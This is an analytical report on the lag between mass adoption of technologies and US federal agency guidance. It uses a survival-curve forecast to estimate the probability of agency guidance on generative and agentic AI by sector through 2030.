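The gap between rules with and without deadlines was much larger at OSHA, but deadlines probably don't explain all of it. GAO examined the 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010, which took from 15 months to 19 years and averaged 93 months. The nine with dates set by Congress or a court averaged 55 months, which implies about 100 months for the other 49. Congress had exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, and it probably sets dates for the rules it considers most urgent. The broader research compares otherwise similar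 rules, so its difference of a few months is a better estimate of the effect of a deadline alone.

Regulators may also move faster when Congress specifically orders a rule. An essay in The Regulatory Review describes a study of almost 350 laws that gave the Interior Department new rulemaking powers. When Congress specifically ordered a rule, the median time to a draft was just over a year, compared with many years when the power was broad. Regulation B and the children's privacy rule fit this finding. Congress also specifically ordered the DEA's registration and the home valuation rule, but those drafts took over 16 years and nearly 13 years, respectively.

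### General powers and licensing

The FTC's ban on deception let it sue in 1994 without writing a rule, and let its staff explain how the ban applied to chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other agencies with general powers were slow to publish guidance. HUD took seven and a half years, although it already had a statute and a regulation on housing ads. The OCC could examine any national bank's lending models throughout the 17 years before it issued its bulletin. General powers explain early enforcement much better than early guidance, and they may even reduce the pressure to write guidance. OSHA, for example, can enforce its general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards, and did so in 2009 after a holiday crowd crushed a shop worker to death.

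Licensing before sale also has a mixed record. The FDA saw its first AI device in 1995 and published guidance about 30 years later. Medicare and the DEA wrote their rules long before telehealth was common, but those rules were mostly restrictions, and loosening them took 11 to 21 years. An agency that controls entry can take its time because delay mostly hurts the companies or patients who want permission.

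### Opposition

The FDA's record is consistent with industry opposition slowing regulators. Its most contested guidance, on software that advises doctors, took more than twice as long as its guidance on phone apps. The SEC's trading halts are the opposite extreme, because the regulated industry wrote the rules for them.

But opposition can't explain why the home valuation rule took 14 years, since it drew only about 50 comments. There is also no sign that bankers fought guidance on credit scoring in the 1980s. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its 2026 changes to Regulation B, most of them opposed, but it had already decided what it wanted and finished in just over five months without altering the proposal. Opposition seems to slow an agency mainly when the agency is undecided or expects to lose in court.

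### Staff and expertise

Expertise helps most when staff see the technology in use. The OCC issued its 1997 bulletin after months in which examiners had found banks misusing scoring models. GAO describes a similar advantage at the Mine Safety and Health Administration, whose inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year. The agency can also draw on a mine safety research group at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. By contrast, OSHA staff usually need an employer's consent to visit a workplace when gathering data for a new standard.

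HUD fits this account too, because it has no examiners inside advertising platforms, and outside researchers produced much of the evidence on ad delivery. The FDA is the main exception. No agency had more information on medical AI, but it used that information to review individual devices. Staff who review applications aren't writing guidance, and the FDA has blamed a shortage of resources for slow guidance in general. None of the cases includes figures for how many people worked on the guidance, so the staffing explanation is hard to test.

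### Changes of administration

Agencies tend to hurry rules out before a new administration takes over. The FDA published its draft on AI devices on 7 January 2025, and the DEA proposed its special registration on 17 January, three days before President Trump took office. This timing fits a pattern reported by the Mercatus Center. When the White House passes to the other party, the outgoing administration's final quarter has produced 17% more regulation on average than the same quarter in non-election years. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) explains that agencies strategically rush rules through when the political climate suits them and wait when it doesn't. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the White House.

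Changes of president have a clearer effect on how long guidance lasts. The OCC's 1997 bulletin lasted through five of them, and the FTC's 2000 paper lasted through two. The CFPB's circulars and HUD's advertising guidance ended within eight months of the change in January 2025. The dates partly explain this contrast, because guidance from 2022 or later can't have lasted much more than four years. Politics also doesn't explain every early ending, since the FDA replaced its guidance on change plans with a new version after eight and a half months.

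### Has procedure slowed rulemaking?

Many American legal scholars think that courts, Congress and the White House have imposed so many requirements on rulemaking that it has "ossified", or become too slow and rigid to use. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested this on 2,718 rules that the Interior Department made between 1950 and 1990, comparing how long proposals took to become final before and after the mid-1970s, when the burden supposedly became heavy.

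| Share of proposals that were final | Proposed 1950–75 | Proposed 1976–90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Within one year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Within two years | Over 90% | About 90% |

Rulemaking slowed down, but only 17 rules took five years or more. In the later period, the department issued over 50% more rules a year and completed about the same share of its proposals. Some of the extra time went into explanation, as the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. An earlier paper, Yackee and Yackee (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might speed rules up at first.

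Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, raised two strong objections to the Yackees' analysis. They counted every rule, although ossification is supposed to affect only the hundred or so most important ones each year. They also measured time from the proposal, after much of the time had already passed. Pierce cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules that took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it.

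The cases here support Pierce's claim that more of the delay comes before a proposal than after it, but not necessarily Pierce's explanation. The home valuation rule took nearly 13 years to reach a proposal and less than 14 months from there. The DEA's registration took over 16 years before the proposal and less than two after it. OSHA's standards averaged about 54 months before the proposal and 39 after it. Pierce blames courts for the early delay, because agencies must draft proposals that will survive a lawsuit. That is plausible for OSHA, whose standards face an unusually strict judicial test, but less convincing for the home valuation agencies, which proposed little more than the standards Congress had listed.

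This difference in starting points also explains why some averages conflict. The Congressional Research Service puts an ordinary rulemaking at one to two years. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found an average of about four years for 16 rules, including some from the FDA and the SEC, but it counted from the start of work on each rule. Those rules took from about one year to nearly 14 years, and GAO warned that they were not representative.

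### Guidance as the quicker route

According to Parrillo's *Challenges Agencies Face in Communicating by Guidance*, agencies can communicate much faster by guidance than by rule. For example, neither the FTC's chatbot posts nor the OCC's framework on AI agents needed public comments.

Guidance loses most of its speed advantage when an agency consults on it. The FDA took between 20 months and almost five years to turn drafts into final guidance, no faster than many rules. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA defends guidance timekeeping but admits one document took 15 years* (2015), the agency explained that comments on a draft have to go back to its medical and scientific experts. An agency can also issue a rule without consultation if it shows good cause. About 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 were published without a proposed version first, according to the Congressional Research Service's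 *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. Whether an agency asks for comments may therefore predict its speed better than whether it is writing guidance or a rule.

### The case for waiting

A long lag is not always a failure. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the idea of a real option, from finance, to regulation. A regulator that postpones a rule, like a company that postpones an investment, keeps the right to act later with better information.

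Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that it understands a new technology correctly. If it does, acting on that understanding prevents $10 million of harm a year for five years; if not, acting costs firms $10 million a year. After one year the regulator will know whether its understanding is correct.

| Choice | Expected value over five years |
| --- | --- |
| Make a permanent rule now | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = $10 million |
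| Wait a year, then act only if the understanding was correct | 0.6 × 40 = $24 million |
| Issue guidance now and withdraw it after a year if it was mistaken | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = $26 million |

In this example, waiting is much better than a permanent rule but slightly worse than guidance that is easy to withdraw. If the regulator were only 50% sure, waiting and guidance would be equally good. So the option argument is strong against early statutes and binding rules but weaker against early guidance. The example leaves out what firms lose when they build compliance programs around guidance that is later withdrawn, as many housing companies did.

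It also assumes that the regulator learns by waiting. Bank supervisors had almost no good evidence on whether credit scores harmed minorities until the Federal Reserve's 2007 study, which happened only because Congress ordered it.

Early rules can also lock in the wrong requirements. Congress dropped two of the conditions in Medicare's first telehealth rules within two years, but the limits on patients' location lasted until the pandemic. OSHA's fastest standard updated the agency's limits on exposure to hazardous substances in 15 months, but a court later struck it down entirely.

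Rinehart also argues that existing law already covers much of what people fear from AI, and he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to it. The FTC's early online fraud cases support him. General law works well against fraud because victims know they have lost money, but it worked badly for targeted housing ads because renters who never saw an ad did not know to complain. HUD left advertisers without specific guidance for seven and a half years while the practice continued.

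That delay also let the technology become entrenched. By the time Meta settled with the Justice Department in 2022, its ad auction had for years determined who saw housing ads. The correction Meta had to add to the existing system made ads more expensive to deliver. Building in rules about delivery at the start would probably have been cheaper, though in 2007 nobody had shown that the auction could sort people by race. Rinehart also accepts that when regulators keep their options open, the firms using a technology bear the uncertainty.

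The evidence favors issuing guidance on general principles early and waiting to set binding details. The early principles should be ones that don't depend on a technology's current form, such as the FTC's advice to put an unexpected fee next to the price.

### Limits of the comparison

Thirteen lags are too few to separate the effects of seven possible causes, and the lags aren't independent. Both credit scoring lags end with the same bulletin, both housing lags end on the same day, and all three telehealth lags start from the same survey. Nine of the 13 rely on stand-in dates for mass adoption. A different stand-in could change the lag for machine-learning devices by several years.

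All the cases in the table are American, and regulators in countries with different institutions may move at different speeds. China's binding rule on generative AI and Singapore's proposed guidelines on AI agents in finance both came before any federal equivalent in the United States.

Selection bias is the more serious problem. Most of the older cases are included because an agency eventually published something about them, which excludes technologies that regulators never addressed. The three unfinished AI cases correct for this only slightly. A fair sample would start with technologies in wide use at some past date, whether or not anyone regulated them, and follow each one forward. Machine-learning models for loan decisions would belong in that sample, but there is no reliable date for when lenders adopted them.

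The comparisons also can't prove causes, a point that The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) makes about case studies of slow rules. A delay that looks like the result of White House review could come from a dispute inside the agency, and distinguishing the two would require a larger, more varied set of cases. A 1992 study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules found barely any link between White House review, a common explanation for delay, and how long a rule took.

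## Forecasting the gaps for generative and agentic AI

Even thirteen lags can support a rough forecast. The simplest approach is to take the lags from similar past cases, called a reference class, and assume that the next lag will come from the same distribution.

A plain average is misleading when some agencies have not yet issued guidance. Suppose three agencies issued guidance one, two and six years after mass adoption, and a fourth has issued nothing after three years. Leaving out the fourth makes agencies look faster than they are. Assuming it will never act makes them look slower than they are, because it has had only three years to act. A survival curve avoids both errors by including the fourth agency for the three years observed and excluding it after that.

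S(t) is the share of cases still without guidance t years after mass adoption. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies S by (n − 1)/n each time an agency issues guidance, where n is the number of cases still waiting just before. In the example, S falls to 3/4 after one year and to 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 after two. Without the fourth agency, S would be 1/3 after two years.

For a case that has already waited t years, the chance of guidance within h more years is

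1 − S(t + h)/S(t)

Dividing by S(t) removes the cases that ended sooner, which reveal little about a sector that has already outlasted them.

### The curve from past cases

The curve below uses the ten cases outside telehealth that have a known lag and the three generative AI cases in which the agency has not yet issued guidance. It excludes telehealth because regulators themselves held down its adoption. The lag for small-business credit scoring is between zero and two and a half years, so the curve uses the midpoint, 15 months.

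| Months after mass adoption | What happened | Cases waiting just before | S(t) afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 0 | FTC guidance on children's data and on generative AI | 13 | 85% |
| 10 | OCC framework on AI agents | 11 | 77% |
| 11 | Generative AI in consumer finance leaves the count, still waiting | 10 | 77% |
| 15 | OCC bulletin, for small-business scoring | 9 | 68% |
| 17 | FTC paper on online ads; generative AI in housing leaves the count | 8 | 60% |
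| 24 | Generative AI in medicine leaves the count | 6 | 60% |
| 28 | FDA guidance on phone apps | 5 | 48% |
| 72 | FDA guidance on machine-learning devices | 4 | 36% |
| 78 | HUD guidance on tenant screening | 3 | 24% |
| 90 | HUD guidance on targeted ads | 2 | 12% |
| 204 | OCC bulletin, for consumer scoring | 1 | 0% |

### Generative AI in housing, step by step

HUD has issued nothing on generative AI about 17 months after the survey that dates its mass adoption among property managers. The chance of guidance by December 2028, two years from now, takes three steps:

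1. The share of cases that outlasted 17 months is S(17) = 59.8%.
2. Two years later the case will be 41 months old, and S(41) = 47.9%.
3. The ratio is 0.479/0.598 = 0.80, so the chance of still waiting is 80% and the chance of guidance is 20%.

Counting the cases gives the same answer. Five cases with a known outcome lasted longer than 17 months, and one of them, phone apps, ended within the next two years. Whether the OCC's framework on agents qualifies as guidance doesn't affect this count, because that case ended before 17 months.

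One success in five is very little evidence, so an 80% confidence range for the chance of success runs from 2% to 58%. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the two older HUD cases are hardly independent.

The estimate also depends on the start date. If a quarter of property managers were using AI tools by early 2024, the case is already about 33 months old. No past case ended between 33 and 57 months, so the formula gives 0%, which is an artifact of the small sample. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 29% (2/7) for the later start date and 17% (1/6) for the earlier one.

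### Fast cases and slow cases

The past gaps were all either at most 28 months or at least six years. The forecast for housing depends almost entirely on which group housing resembles.

| Cases used | Guidance by Dec 2027 | By Dec 2028 | By Dec 2031 | By Dec 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 20% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Fast only (28 months or less) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slow only (six years or more) | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

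The 100% comes from a single case. More seriously, these groups sort the cases by how quickly guidance came, which is what the forecast is meant to predict and nobody can know in advance. A forecaster can, however, know which agency is responsible. HUD's two earlier lags were both over six years, while the FTC's longest, counting its later guidance on phone ads and article-style ads, was about two years. So the probability for housing should be below the 20% from the full curve, even before considering any recent HUD action.

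### Why first guidance does not close a gap for good

The survival curve measures only the time to first guidance, but agencies sometimes withdraw guidance later. The next table counts the years since mass adoption in which guidance was in force, up to December 2026. Replacement guidance counts as continuing the original.

| Case | Years since mass adoption | Years with guidance in force | Share |
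| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online advertising | 28.0 | 26.6 | 95% |
| Credit scoring, small-business loans | 30.8 | 28.9 | 94% |
| Medical phone apps | 15.6 | 13.2 | 85% |
| Credit scoring, consumer loans | 46.9 | 28.9 | 62% |
| Tenant screening (if the guidance is still in force) | 9.3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| Machine-learning devices | 8.0 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Targeted housing ads | 10.2 | 1.4 | 14% |

Guidance was in force for about 70% of these years, but most of that coverage came from older documents. In the three cases where regulators first issued guidance in 2024, the share is 22%. Long waits explain most of the difference. Even if HUD had kept its advertising guidance, guidance would have covered only about 25% of the years for targeted ads.

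Withdrawal will matter more in future if guidance stays as short-lived as it has been recently. If an agency takes W years on average to issue guidance, and each document lasts L years, guidance is in force for L/(L + W) of the time in the long run. That share is 79% with HUD's 7½-year wait for advertising guidance and the OCC bulletin's 29-year life, but 16% with the same wait and the 17-month life of HUD's own guidance. An agency that issued guidance as quickly as the FTC did in 2000, but withdrew it after 17 months, would have guidance in force only half the time.

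Recent evidence suggests that guidance on AI may be short-lived. Between June 2022 and April 2024, the CFPB and HUD published four documents on algorithms in lending and housing, and by September 2025 they had withdrawn three. That month OSTP (2025), the White House science office, asked the public which federal rules and guidance "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Guidance can also disappear without being withdrawn. Berry (2026), in *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*, found that the CFPB had quietly removed over a decade of consumer guidance and public records from its website, which makes the guidance harder for lenders to follow even if it is still in effect.

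### The size of a gap

Two gaps of equal length can affect very different numbers of people. A better measure multiplies users by time. If a share *a* of people use a technology when the gap opens, and the share grows by *g* a year, a gap of T years has the size

aT + gT²/2

For online advertising, 26.2% of households were online when the gap began in December 1998, and the share grew by about 9.2 percentage points a year. Over 17 months, that comes to 46 household-years online per 100 households, with 37 from the initial share and 9 from growth.

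The share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 23% in February 2024 to 44% two years later, or 10.5 points a year. The internet grew at a similar speed once it had reached about a quarter of the public. A hypothetical 17-month gap starting in February 2024 would have measured 43 adult-years per 100 adults, slightly less than the gap for online advertising. It is hypothetical because the FTC had already published its first posts on chatbots by then.

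The size of the real gap in medicine is harder to estimate. The share of physicians using AI rose from 48% in 2024 to 72% in early 2026, which amounts to about 120 physician-years of use per 100 physicians over two years. Most of that use probably falls outside the FDA's authority. The gap is about 29 physician-years per 100 physicians if we count only help with diagnosis, which 12% of physicians used AI for in 2024 and 17% in 2026.

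The gap in adult-years grows faster than the wait because the number of users keeps rising. If ChatGPT's growth continued and adults waited 7½ years for guidance, as housing advertisers did, the gap would be roughly 470 adult-years per 100 adults. That is ten times the online advertising gap, for a wait about five times as long. The measure counts exposure, not harm, so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as one who relies on it to dispute a bank charge.

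### What the agencies have planned

The curve ignores everything known about the agencies today, and some of that is informative.

**Bank supervisors.** The promised request for information on banks' use of AI has the clearest precedent. On 29 March 2021, the three bank supervisors, the CFPB and the National Credit Union Administration requested comments on the same subject, according to the CFPB's *Agencies Seek Wide Range of Views*. They asked how banks governed AI and, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021), whether further clarification was needed. No joint guidance devoted to AI seems to have followed. The closest thing to a response was the model guidance of April 2026, five years later.

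The 2021 request is a good reason to doubt the view in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) that the new request is a sign of coming formal guidance. If the agencies published the new request early in 2027 and then moved at the same speed as after the 2021 one, guidance would arrive in 2032. On 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she wanted to assess whether the Fed's AI guidance was "fit for the future", but also expected other risk-management practices to support generative and agentic AI in the meantime, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. In June regulators were still trying to understand banks' uses of AI and were "not yet being prescriptive", according to unnamed sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

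However, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC could copy the framework that the OCC (2026) published in November. They may not do so quickly, since the FDIC took six years to adopt the 2011 model guidance.

**The CFPB.** Nothing suggests that the CFPB is working on generative AI in lending. PYMNTS's *CFPB Adopts ‘Lighter Touch’ Bank Supervision Amid Funding Battle* (2026) reports that lenders now find it easier to get a passing grade from its examiners. The agency could still affect AI agents through a rule on open banking, which concerns consumers' rights to share their financial data. *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026) reports that in August the administration was reviewing a proposal the CFPB was about to release. Even without mentioning agents, such a rule could determine how a customer's agent connects to a bank account, and so whether banks may keep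 blocking it. A right to share data would not by itself let the agent move money.

The FDA has a discussion paper on generative AI but no draft guidance yet, and its drafts have taken at least 20 months to become final. The wait could be shorter, because the life-cycle guidance planned for fiscal 2027 would count if its final text addressed generative AI by name.

The FTC has proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, and its leadership supports finishing it. The agency has nothing comparable pending on AI agents.

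**HUD.** New guidance on chatbots would sit badly with HUD's criteria for keeping old guidance, since no statute requires it.

### The White House, the states and the 2028 election

The administration's general attitude lowers the odds of guidance everywhere. On 29 September it announced an accord with the AI industry. Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The order signed that day replaces the term "artificial intelligence" (White House 2026, *Fact Sheet*), so anyone scoring a forecast about AI guidance will have to count documents that use only the new term.

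State action probably reduces the pressure on federal agencies a little. State bank examiners already have questions to ask about AI, so a state-chartered bank has something to go on even if the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issue no guidance. A federal law overriding state AI laws would remove some of what the states provide without creating any federal guidance. State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* suggests watching the Justice Department task force's first lawsuits and how quickly courts rule. It named two state laws as likely first targets, but one of them, Colorado's, no longer exists.

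Agencies tend to hurry guidance out before a change of party, and new leaders tend to withdraw it. The election on 7 November 2028 has roughly even odds of leading to such a change in January 2029. Three of four documents were withdrawn after the last change of party, so a politically disputed document from 2027 or 2028 has about a 1/2 × 3/4 = 38% chance of being withdrawn soon after January 2029. A new administration could also issue its own guidance, so most of the increase in the forecasts for HUD and the CFPB comes after 2028.

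### Existing forecasts and the objection from speed

No public prediction question seems to ask when a sector regulator will issue guidance on AI. The nearest ones concern Congress and the president.

| Question | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 1%, 19 days before the deadline |
| Federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 (Metaculus) | 65%, from 25 forecasters |
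| Federal AI safety law or executive order in 2026 (Manifold) | 26% |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws by 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | 24% |

The gap between 1% and 65% probably reflects timing and wording more than real disagreement. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows the crowd at 1% when Congress had less than three weeks left. The rules in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* also excluded executive orders, agency regulations under existing law and non-binding guidelines, which together cover everything the agencies in these cases produce. The 65% comes from Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, where the middle half of forecasts ran from 49% to 90%.

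The questions about 2026 come from small markets. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* resolves yes only if the measure places a new safety duty on private companies. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* counts even a law that only penalizes states for regulating AI. These questions matter here mainly because a federal statute could order agencies to write guidance by a fixed date.

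The main objection to forecasting from older technologies is that AI moves faster than they did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supports this objection by scoring 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months mostly took six to 18. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow.

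Expert forecasts for 2025 alone look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Todd's result is a strong warning about predicting what AI can do, but weaker evidence about how fast HUD or the FDA will publish a document. Predicting an agency's timing is much closer to the geopolitical questions that superforecasters are good at. Faster AI affects the forecast mostly by moving the starting date. If AI agents reach a quarter of landlords in 2027 instead of 2030, the gap opens three years earlier, but HUD's usual pace stays the same.

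AI's rapid pace could still shorten some lags. The FTC's posts on chatbots and the OCC's framework on agents are among the five fastest responses on the curve, and both agencies acted while the public was paying close attention. But a rapid pace can also be a reason to wait, as it was when the bank supervisors left agents out in April. With two quick AI cases and three unfinished ones, there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

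### Probabilities by sector

Each probability below is the chance that the named federal agency issues a final document addressing the technology by name. Drafts, proposals, speeches and lawsuits don't count. The FTC issued its first guidance in 2023, so its forecast is for a new document. The "curve" column gives the unadjusted chance by the end of 2028 and is blank where nobody has measured mass adoption. If a quarter of an industry were using agents today, the curve would give 29%.

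| Sector and technology | Curve, end of 2028 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | In force at end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing (HUD), generative AI | 20% | 3% | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Housing (HUD), agents | – | 1% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Lending (CFPB), generative AI | 38% | 3% | 7% | 25% | 20% |
| Lending (CFPB), agents | – | 7% | 15% | 35% | 30% |
| Lending (Federal Reserve or FDIC), generative AI or agents | 38% | 20% | 40% | 65% | 60% |
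| Medicine (FDA), generative AI | 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 55% |
| Medicine (FDA), agents | – | 2% | 7% | 25% | 25% |
| Consumer protection (FTC), generative AI | – | 55% | 65% | 80% | 60% |
| Consumer protection (FTC), agents | – | 15% | 30% | 50% | 45% |

These adjusted figures are judgments, but the reasoning behind most of them is simple enough to check:

- **HUD** gets a quarter of the curve's figure because of its long past lags and its recent withdrawals.
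- **The CFPB on agents** depends on the open-banking rule. A 70% chance that the CFPB finishes it by the end of 2028, times a 20% chance that the text addresses agents, gives about 15%.
- **The Federal Reserve and the FDIC** share one row because a document covering generative AI would almost certainly cover agents. The OCC's text raises the odds and the overdue request for information lowers them, which leaves the forecast close to the curve.
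- **The FDA on generative AI** has an 80% chance of finishing its life-cycle guidance by the end of 2028 and perhaps a 30% chance of addressing generative AI in it. That gives 24%, and a separate document adds a few points.
- **The FTC on generative AI** loses the most between publication and 2030. A statement that takes sides against state laws is an obvious target for a new chairman. Of the 65% in the table, about 40 points would survive a possible change of party, and new documents in 2029 and 2030 would add about 20.

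The mid-range probabilities could easily be off by 15 or 20 percentage points. The low ones are more likely to be off by a factor of two or three, probably because they are too low, since they leave little room for surprises such as a scandal.

The following events would change the forecasts for the end of 2028 the most.

| Event | Forecast affected | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank supervisors publish their request for information by mid-2027 | Federal Reserve or FDIC | 50%; 30% if they don't |
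| The CFPB's open-banking proposal covers agents by name | CFPB, agents | About 50% |
| The FDA publishes a draft on generative AI by September 2027 | FDA, generative AI | 45% |
| Congress orders HUD to issue guidance by a date before 2028 | HUD, generative AI | 40% |
| Agents cause large, widely reported losses at several banks | Federal Reserve or FDIC | 65% |
| The same losses | CFPB, agents | 35% |

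The 40% for HUD is low because agencies miss most of their statutory deadlines. The last two rows are the most uncertain, since the only close precedent is the SEC's response to the flash crash. Unlike the stock exchanges after the crash, banks have no agreed text on outside agents to give a regulator. Losses of a few hundred dollars each for thousands of customers might not prompt any response.
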